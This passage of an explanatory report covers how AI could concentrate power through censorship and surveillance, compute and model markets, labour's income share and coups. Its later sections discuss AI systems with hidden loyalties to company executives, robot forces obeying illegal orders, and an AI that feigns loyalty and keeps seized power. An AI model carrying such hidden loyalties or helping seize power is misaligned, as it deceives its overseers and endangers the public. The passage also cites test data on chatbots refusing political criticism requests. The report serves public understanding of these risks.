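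Heavy importers also became democracies less often (1 of 21, compared with 5 of 23 light importers), but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If imports made no difference, at most one of the six transitions would still occur among heavy importers about 11% of the time.

### Language models and censorship

The data in both studies end by 2021, before the spread of chatbots. More recent evidence about language models mostly concerns censorship. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the Chinese app WeChat who joked about the conversation in a private message to a colleague. The message disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it.

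Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, writes that AI has not replaced human censors. Software scans posts and messages, and people judge the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents about surveillance systems that China exports similarly describe AI flagging "suspicious" users and analysts deciding what to do about them. It is unclear whether AI has made control cheaper overall. One Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on domestic security at 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, above its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

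In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviews political scientists Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who study Chinese censorship. Pan explains that China requires chatbots on its domestic market to censor their answers. She asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong, the whole chat vanished, including the ticket information. Roberts argues that chatbots make censorship easier because most people rely on a few of them, and China can block the foreign ones and control the rest. But many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Pan points out that users can modify them to remove some of the political restrictions.

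Censorship can also affect models in other countries. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to give answers that align with the state. Fortune (2026) describes tests of 10 Chinese and American models for a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The testers, working from Australia, asked for political criticism concerning 10 countries. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, although refusal rates varied widely between models. Such refusals could make it harder for exiles and foreign critics to use AI against a government, but the tests did not measure whether they help that government stay in power.

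### How repression spoils information

Rulers want to silence opponents but also to know how angry the public is. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) explains why these aims conflict. Frightened people hide their views, so a government can miss growing discontent until a small incident sets off mass protests, as happened in East Germany and Tunisia. Some autocracies therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. Farrell argues that AI trained on bad data will inherit its faults, in reply to the historian Yuval Harari, who had argued that AI would let autocracies gather and use information centrally better than democracies could.

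Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* tested this problem on censorship. According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. The AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. People had been avoiding sensitive statements, so the training data contained few examples of what they would say once they stopped being afraid. Adding more posts of the same kind barely improved accuracy.

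Farrell reports that accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could speak more openly. Yang and Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, likewise conclude that data from democracies are valuable for repressive AI. Law, however, writes that outside data do not make up for the bias, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. Both views can be right if outside data correct only part of the bias. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect more examples of coded speech.

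Yang's result may not carry over fully to current language models. These models are trained on huge amounts of text from many countries, so they may detect criticism that is rare on Chinese platforms. But a government that uses a censored model may weaken its own surveillance. In Truex's interview, Roberts says that DeepSeek refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong.

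Fear distorts what people write more than it distorts data about their faces or where they work, although protesters can wear masks and leave their phones at home. Face recognition could therefore help police find known activists even if the government had little idea what everyone else thought.

Roberts argues that AI could reduce one old source of bad information, rulers' dependence on informants and officials with interests of their own. But Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, expect officials to distort the data fed into AI systems. Local officials may hide incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance.

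### Surveillance and mass protest

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps governments identify known people and filter predictable content. They doubt that it can pick out future opponents from a whole population without either raising many false alarms, which create resentment, or missing many threats. They argue that this dilemma leads governments to tighten control and then suddenly loosen it.

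China's Covid-19 Health Code app gave each person a green, yellow or red status and could stop them from travelling. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to keep them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to detect. The government lifted many restrictions in December, but it also detained or pressured some protesters.

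In Iran, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the headscarf rules, but many women kept breaking the rules. The cameras also did not prevent protests by millions of people in January 2026. The government survived by using extreme violence, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

Both governments stayed in power, so these cases show that surveillance can fail to prevent mass protest, but not that it is useless to rulers. They are also a biased sample, because a protest that surveillance prevented leaves little trace. The Chinese procurement data partly avoid this problem because they allow comparison between places with different amounts of police AI. The two kinds of evidence may be consistent, because police can single out the organisers of a small protest but cannot detain everyone once millions are in the streets.

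The resentment surveillance creates depends on whom it affects. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials will tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a threat. She thinks the 2022 backlash came because lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. If most people experience surveillance mainly as less street crime, they may not object to it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. Any imperfect system faces this trade-off, but a more accurate one can reduce both kinds of error. Roberts notes that a more accurate system might provoke less backlash, which could strengthen surveillance.

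## How AI concentrates economic power

AI can also concentrate power when no government is trying to control anyone. Business can shift from many firms to a few, because larger firms gain more from AI. Income and influence can shift from workers to the people who own the machines, because AI does work that employers used to pay people to do. Either shift can happen without the other. If a hundred competing companies replaced their staff with software, workers would lose income and influence even though no company dominated. A single company that sold all the AI tools could overcharge its customers without wages falling, if people were still needed to operate the tools.

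### Why AI rewards size

Developers pay for much of a language model before anyone uses it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish three costs. Training the general model costs the same however many people use it. Adapting it to a particular job costs much less, and running it costs a little for each answer. If training costs F, serving one customer costs v and there are n customers, the average cost per customer is F/n + v. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. That training cost works out to $130 per customer with one million customers and $1.30 with 100 million.

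Language models have economies of scale. They also have economies of scope, because one model can check code, edit text and plan a holiday. A developer that has paid for training can therefore enter another industry for little more than the cost of adapting the model.

Rising training costs limit how many developers can survive. Suppose customers together pay M a year above the cost of serving them, and a developer must spend F a year to keep up with the best. Then at most M/F developers can cover their costs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute (the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI) roughly tripled each year for leading models. If F triples each year while M doubles, this maximum falls by a third every year. But M may keep up with F. Anthropic's revenue, expressed as a yearly rate, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first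 quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

Newcomers also struggle to get data and staff. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, which favours companies with large stores of their own data. Researchers prefer employers with enough compute for advanced work, so a new company often has to pay more to hire them away.

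Some companies own several stages of production, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail. Vertical integration can lower prices, because separate suppliers would each add a markup, but it also lets a company deny rivals something they need. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, so it could have used the contract to cripple OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon too, so it now depends on a small group of very large suppliers instead of one.

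Search engines and social networks went through years of fierce competition before a few companies won. Korinek and Vipra see some of the same forces in AI, but network effects, one of the strongest, are weaker because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. They also describe a force specific to AI, in which a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Its lead will grow as long as progress does not become too much harder.

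### Owning, renting and using compute

Hyperscalers are companies that own very large fleets of data centres and, in most cases, rent out computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned around 25%, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

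These estimates start from chip makers' sales. Nvidia, the largest seller, discloses that its biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides those purchases mainly by using analysts' estimates, according to its *Methodology*. The figure for the five companies together is therefore more certain than most of the individual shares.

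The companies that use the most compute are often not the ones that own it. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time, include OpenAI and Anthropic, and both rent almost everything they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
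|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, almost three times what OpenAI used. But about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs search and advertising, so its frontier AI lab may have had less compute than OpenAI.

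The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. In its main scenario, Epoch AI assumes that about 16 million were running at the time, which would put the five at 38% of the total. If chips took longer to install, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share was about half.

Renting computing capacity divides control of it between the owner and the user, who are sometimes direct competitors. The owner decides who gets the capacity when a contract ends, and at what price, while the user decides what to build with it and wins the customers. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, which makes a rival chatbot and now belongs to SpaceX.

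The largest users of compute may soon hold a much bigger share of it. In a deliberately simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. After t years their share is 20% × (4/3)^t, which passes 40% after about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% after five. The growth rates come from only two years of data. The two companies would also eventually run out of other people's chips to rent, and could then grow only as fast as the world total.

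### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares every firm's percentage market share and adds up the results. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, and one between 1,000 and 1,800 is moderately concentrated. The 1,800 threshold is a convention, which the authorities raised to 2,500 in 2010 and restored in 2023. Ferguson, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in 2025 that the agency would keep using the 2023 guidelines until it adopted revisions.

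If Google holds about 25% of AI compute and the other four hyperscalers hold about 11.5% each, the five contribute

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154 points.

That is equivalent to about nine firms of equal size. The other four firms actually have unequal shares, which raises the index. If one of them held 18% and the other three split the rest of the four's combined share evenly, the five firms would contribute about 1,210 points. The remaining 29% of compute would add only about 140 points if six more companies held nearly 5% each. With both adjustments, the index is still about 1,350, well below 1,800.

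US authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it creates a firm with more than 30% of the market and raises the concentration index by more than 100 points. A merger between owners of AI compute could still meet that test. If Google, which holds 25%, bought a company with 11.5%, it would hold 36.5% and the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 11.5 = 575 points. But a court would first have to accept that ownership of AI compute is a market, and it might not, because companies that rent out chips compete differently from companies that keep them.

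Other parts of the industry are far more concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each stage of production:

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, measured on one platform | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Packaging that joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
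| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The figure for model use happens to match the one for compute ownership, but it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many developers' models. The figure therefore leaves out large companies that buy directly from a developer.

### What the index misses

The index treats every company as independent, so it would count Google, Amazon and Anthropic as three unconnected firms, even though Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and rent compute to it. Partnerships can also replace mergers. Korinek and Vipra describe how, in 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology. Later that year, OpenAI required the investors in a funding round, including Nvidia, to agree not to invest in its rivals.

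The result also depends on who is counted. If computing power is counted by who uses it rather than who owns it, the five frontier developers contribute only about 330 points, assuming 16 million H100 equivalents are in operation. Counting countries instead of companies raises the figure. Akimitsu's index for the developers of frontier models was around 490 in 2025, but over 5,500 in 2026 when he grouped the developers by country, because almost all of them are American or Chinese.

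Market share also does not measure what its holder could do with it. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1% to that cost. But a manufacturer with no gallium could not make the chip at all. Akimitsu concludes that the danger at such bottlenecks comes from losing supply rather than from paying more.

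A firm can win a large market share by being better or cheaper, so a high concentration score does not prove harm. A moderate score matters more as the market grows. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could eventually do any cognitive work, the market for it would be the entire economy.

### Forces that spread economic power

The evidence that AI markets are becoming more open is strongest for the models themselves. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. One was xAI, which had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, though only by spending heavily.

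According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of developers with a model that offers the best quality at a given price has also risen, from two to eight over the past three years, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

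Prices have also fallen steeply. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. Customers may not spend less, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. At a fifth of the old price, an agent that uses ten times as many tokens costs twice as much per task.

Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from June, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a combined index of many tests. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Other measures mostly show a longer lag:

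- Private tests: *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are not public and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests.
- Cyber security: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. British government testers found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

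Businesses care more about whether a model can do the job than about its rank. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. American companies are adopting such models. A congressional report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). It attributes the models' popularity to low cost, quality and ease of customisation, but calls the trend a security risk. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, although its customers have chosen to shop around and may not be typical.

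### Whether a short lag still matters

When downloadable models are only a few months behind the best ones, they limit what the leading developers can charge for routine work. A business that can download a slightly older model and pay just for the computing will pay extra only for what newer models do better.

The lag matters more where being first brings a lasting gain. A company with early access to a better model could find flaws in other people's software before they can, or sign up customers who later find it hard to switch. The same lag could also come to mean a larger gap in ability. If AI sped up research until a year's progress at the current pace took four months, a developer four months behind would be as far behind as one trailing by a year is now.

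Open weights also do not provide the compute needed to run a model. A business that rents chips from a hyperscaler to run a downloaded model depends on the hyperscaler instead of the model's developer. Epoch AI projects that hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, which few newcomers could match. Developers can also stop releasing open models at any time, though nobody can recall the ones already released.

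Companies compete to supply AI models, but there is less competition in the hardware those models depend on. A customer can switch chatbots in an afternoon, while building a rival to ASML or TSMC would take many years.

### How owners can gain on workers

Even perfect competition between AI companies would not settle how the gains divide between workers and owners. A simple economic model shows what is at stake. Let K be the quantity of machines, including AI, and L the quantity of labour, and suppose that they produce output

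Y = (0.4√K + 0.6√L)².

If employers compete for workers, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. With L = 1, this gives

wage = 0.6 × (0.4√K + 0.6), and labour's share of income = 0.6 / (0.4√K + 0.6).

| Machines (K) | Output | Wage | Owners' income | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.96 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 25 | 6.76 | 1.56 | 5.20 | 23% |
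| 100 | 21.16 | 2.76 | 18.40 | 13% |

As machines increase a hundredfold, the wage rises from 0.60 to 2.76, so workers can buy 4.6 times as much. But owners' income rises 46-fold, so labour's share of income falls from 60% to 13%.

The fall in labour's share depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 2 in this model. At an elasticity of 1, labour's share would stay at 60% however many machines there were. Below 1, it would rise as machines were added, because workers would be scarce and machines couldn't easily do their work. Much of the disagreement about AI and wages is therefore about whether some human work will remain hard to replace.

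The wage rises in the table partly because labour keeps its weight of 0.6. AI could reduce that weight by taking over tasks that only people could do before. If labour's weight fell to 0.2, the weight on machines rose to 0.8 and K grew only from 1 to 4, the wage would drop from 0.60 to 0.36 even though output more than tripled. Workers therefore do well only if machines multiply faster than they take over new tasks.

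Labour's share also doesn't measure who owns the machines. If every worker held an equal stake in them, such as through a pension or a public fund, each would receive a full share of the 21.16 units of output. Labour's falling share would then hardly matter for living standards.

Adding machines would still weaken workers' bargaining power, which depends partly on what happens when they refuse to work. With one unit of machines, output without any labour falls from 1.00 to 0.16, so a general strike cuts production by 84%. With 100 units, output falls from 21.16 to 16, a loss of 24%. Workers in the second economy earn far more but have much less leverage, a change that a country tracking only wages would miss. Some groups, such as the technicians who maintain data centres, would keep more leverage than the average suggests. Workers can also use votes and laws to protect their interests, unless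 the owners' wealth lets them control those too.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly concerns young people. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026). The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen.

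Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). That points to a weaker economy or some other common cause, which could also explain part of the decline elsewhere.

The American and French findings fit a pattern in which employers keep their existing staff and recruit fewer beginners. Total employment would then fall slowly, as older workers leave and employers don't replace them. But these studies count jobs and hires, and steady employment would not rule out a large shift of income towards owners. In the model above, labour's share of income collapses even though everybody stays employed.

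## How AI could concentrate political and military power

A ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and taxpayers to fund both. All of them can refuse, delay or change sides. If AI did their work, a ruler would have less reason to care what they think, and somebody who wanted to seize power would need fewer helpers.

### Why the number of helpers matters

Suppose a president who has lost an election needs ten officers to keep the winner out of office, and a single refusal would stop the plan. If each officer has a 20% chance of refusing and they decide independently, the probability that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If machines that always comply replace eight of the officers, and the other two are still as likely to refuse, the probability rises to 0.8², or 64%.

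But officers don't decide independently. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh used data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Most officers want to avoid both a civil war and being on the losing side, so they back whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore rush to seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. For the same reason, a small part of an army can succeed if the rest don't know what their colleagues think and do nothing.

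Shared expectations make refusals cluster. Suppose that half the time the news favours the president and each officer has only a 5% chance of refusing, while the other half it goes against him and each has a 35% chance. An officer's overall chance of refusing is still 20%, but the chance that everyone complies changes:

| How officers decide | All comply, ten needed | All comply, two needed |
|---|---|---|
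| Independently | 11% | 64% |
| Partly influenced by the same news | 31% | 66% |
| All the same way | 80% | 80% |

If all officers act alike, a plotter gains nothing by needing fewer of them, and the outcome depends on who controls the news. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the coup plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's side spread word that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off their attack on parliament.

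Singh argues that officers' political beliefs hardly matter during a coup. A small calculation shows when that is plausible. Let p be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Ending up on the losing side costs the officer 10, whichever side it is, and joining the coup costs a further d in conscience. The officer joins if

10(1 − p) + d < 10p, or p > (10 + d)/20.

An officer with no scruples joins when success looks more likely than not. If d is 2, the threshold rises to 60%, and a convincing broadcast might still make success look that likely, but if d is 10, no broadcast is enough.

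In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Orbach (2017) points to cases where beliefs did matter. The German plotters of July 1944 assumed soldiers would not follow them while Hitler lived, and their support collapsed once it became clear he had survived. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion by junior officers was doomed once the emperor, whose authority even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put it down. Orbach also notes that seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely took place in Ghana. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review in The Strategy Bridge, adds that one of the coups Singh uses to support his theory failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

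Both accounts help explain why automated forces would differ from human ones. A robot built to obey one person has no scruples and does not wait to see who is winning. Its obedience would also give the remaining human officers reason to expect the coup to succeed.

### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three risk factors. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

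One risk factor is a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders. Officials could leave this conflict unresolved because they were in a hurry, even if none of them wanted a coup.

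The same could happen in the police and the civil service. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator with robot police and soldiers could suppress uprisings. It adds that a cyber-attacker might take control of an automated army, not just disable it. In government offices, loyal AI would replace people who can now resign, leak a document or interpret an order narrowly. It would also supply cheap labour to exercise legal powers that governments lack the staff to use fully, so a leader could enforce minor laws strictly against opponents alone.

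An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while secretly serving someone else. Forethought considers senior executives of AI companies the most likely culprits, since they have the most control over how AI is built. If a company used a compromised system to develop later ones, the loyalty could spread to systems that an army then bought. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the models of the time were not capable enough to hide such an agenda from thorough testing. The concern is that later models might be, and that one company's technology might be so far ahead that no outsider could check it properly.

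The third risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. Davidson expects a leading company could run hundreds of millions of copies of a system as good as top human experts. One per cent of that capacity would be like having more than a million people working on a plan to seize power. The copies could look for legal loopholes, write campaign messages, break into military networks or design weapons. A head of state could also ask them how to get loyal AI systems into the army.

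In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the risk of such a coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". Forethought's report gives no probability. Davidson thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop the most powerful AI and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. He is less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as planting hidden loyalties in AI systems, or that the plan would work. He suggested about 40% for each of two such steps, which gives 16%, and treated that as roughly 10%.

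The estimate would be 4% if both steps had a 20% chance and 36% if both had a 60% chance, so it supports little more than the conclusion that the risk is neither negligible nor overwhelming. Davidson also said the total might need to be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a president.

### When a state no longer needs its taxpayers

A government could also gradually become less responsive to its citizens without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes how AI could concentrate political power through power grabs, economic forces and interference with public understanding.

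The economic argument is that AI could weaken governments' financial interest in their people. Governments now benefit from having healthy, educated citizens, who produce more and pay more tax. If citizens provide 80% of a government's revenue, a protest in which they withhold half of that money costs the government 40% of its income. If AI companies later provide 90% of the revenue and citizens only 10%, the same protest costs 5%. Davidson argues that industrialisation helped democracy to emerge because countries gained from having an educated and free population, and that AI could reverse this.

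Forethought compares the situation to the "resource curse" in countries rich in oil or minerals. A government funded by oil can keep taxes low, buy support and pay its security forces without bargaining with the public. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income, but political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy.

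Haber and Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can reflect other lasting differences between countries rather than an effect of oil. They followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for rising oil income to make them more autocratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the revenue.

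If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI revenue would depend on how much of it the government captures. Existing institutions probably matter too, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. AI differs from oil in two ways that have opposing effects on a government's power. AI might replace the human soldiers and officials that oil states still need. But AI revenue would come from private companies with their own interests, so a government that depended on them might serve those companies rather than rule as it pleased. 80,000 Hours expects that elections could continue in such a country but lose much of their influence, partly because events would move too fast for voters to respond.

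Even then, citizens could vote for a different tax system or a public stake in AI companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that concentrated power alone does not prove permanent disempowerment, and that an argument for that conclusion must explain why the available means of correction fail.

People might not oppose a concentration of power because they don't notice it or are misled about it. Companies and officials may keep their strongest AI systems secret, and advice from AI systems may favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended it. Wealthy groups could also use AI to lobby each legislator individually. In a scenario by 80,000 Hours, citizens ask their AI assistants about a merger between the two largest AI companies. The assistants run on those companies' models and give persuasive arguments for the merger.

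80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of its three mechanisms and doubts that it alone would lead to extreme concentration of power, but it could make the other two harder to stop. The experts it consulted disagree about which of the three matters most. AI could also help the public, for example by making government more transparent or by combining many people's preferences into a decision.

### Models that only some people can use

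One condition for exclusive access to advanced AI already exists in a mild form. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, according to Forethought, and some models never reach the public.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

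The security case for such restrictions is strong. The skill that lets an attacker break into a system also lets a defender find and repair its weak points. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can strike before defenders finish their repairs, so it makes sense to give defenders access first.

Early access also gives power. The company chooses whose systems become safer first, and those with access can find weaknesses in other people's systems, while outsiders have no equivalent tool for checking what they do. Two months of early access for many organisations is far from the exclusive control that Forethought fears, but the inequality would grow if the delay became longer, the group smaller or the gap in ability wider. If models became more dangerous, companies would have good security reasons to make all three changes.

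Forethought distinguishes between limiting access to a dangerous model and giving only one actor access. If several independent bodies can use the model, they can watch one another without making it available to every criminal. However, wider access also means that more users have to be monitored.

### Rival developers, slow armies and stable democracies

Competition may prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. No developer has most of the world's compute, and open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. Davidson thinks even two independent developers would reduce the risk considerably. Each company's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one system control a robot and give the other the power to shut it down.

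Rival AI developers are a better check on a company than on a head of state, who may decide which software the army's robots run, since a rival can't simply install its own. The number of developers could also fall if AI that improves itself gives one of them a large lead, or if a government merges the leading projects. A US congressional commission has called for a national AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rival states may limit what a government can do abroad, but they don't protect its citizens from it, and fear of them is a reason to automate the army quickly.

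Armies may automate slowly. The military analyst Paul Scharre says that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez, but he also warns that competition might force armies to hand control to machines. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes. However, a missile system that can fire on its own cannot replace soldiers in tasks such as occupying a ministry or guarding prisoners.

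Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different systems rather than identical robot soldiers. Contractors and security staff would examine these systems, partly to keep out foreign spies, so a company could find it very hard to secretly gain control of them all. But a plotter may not need them all, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

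History is also reassuring about mature democracies, where almost none of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 took place. Forethought explains that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, and argues that robots could remove this protection. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical record alone. But courts, opposition parties, regional governments and a free press also make a coup harder to complete, and automating the army would not immediately remove them.

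Elected leaders have more often weakened democracies from within. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power in 1999, and it lost almost all its checks on the president over the next two decades. In Hungary in the 2010s, Viktor Orbán's government pressured the media and changed the electoral system. Even without armed robots, AI could help leaders like these by planning their strategy and replacing officials who object. It could help their opponents just as much, unless the leader controls access to the best systems.

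### Whether AI would refuse, and whether plotters could trust it

AI developers could train their systems to refuse unlawful orders. In the toy case, each of the ten human officers could refuse, whereas ten thousand robots that run the same model will probably all respond to an order in the same way. A model that reliably refuses to help with a coup is therefore a better safeguard than the ten officers, but if the model has a flaw or someone has changed its instructions, the whole force may obey.

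Specifying what the model should refuse is also difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may disagree about what is legal. Forethought notes that military AI currently follows instructions and leaves legal judgements to human operators. A head of state could argue that robots should likewise simply obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text prohibits it.

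A model that follows the law too rigidly could cause a different harm. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Human soldiers can decide for themselves that a law has lost its legitimacy, but an automated army will follow whatever its designers decided in advance. Davidson agreed that governments should think carefully about this before automating their forces.

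Finally, plotters would have to trust their own AI. If a company can build a system with a hidden loyalty to its chief executive, the executive should worry that the system is only pretending to be loyal and would keep the power it seized. Filan argued that even a 5% chance of this might deter executives who already have comfortable lives.

Davidson replied that the company might have better tests than outsiders and strong evidence that its system was loyal. A company already willing to sell the system widely would also have accepted much of the risk. But he accepted that a plotter would want to get the system into the army faster than rivals could, and that a company worried about its AI's real goals would hesitate to move that fast. This hesitation protects the public only if the plotter doubts the AI's loyalty. A president who wrongly trusted the robots might still order a coup, and the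 public would lose control whether or not the robots obeyed.

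## How AI affects shared knowledge and public debate

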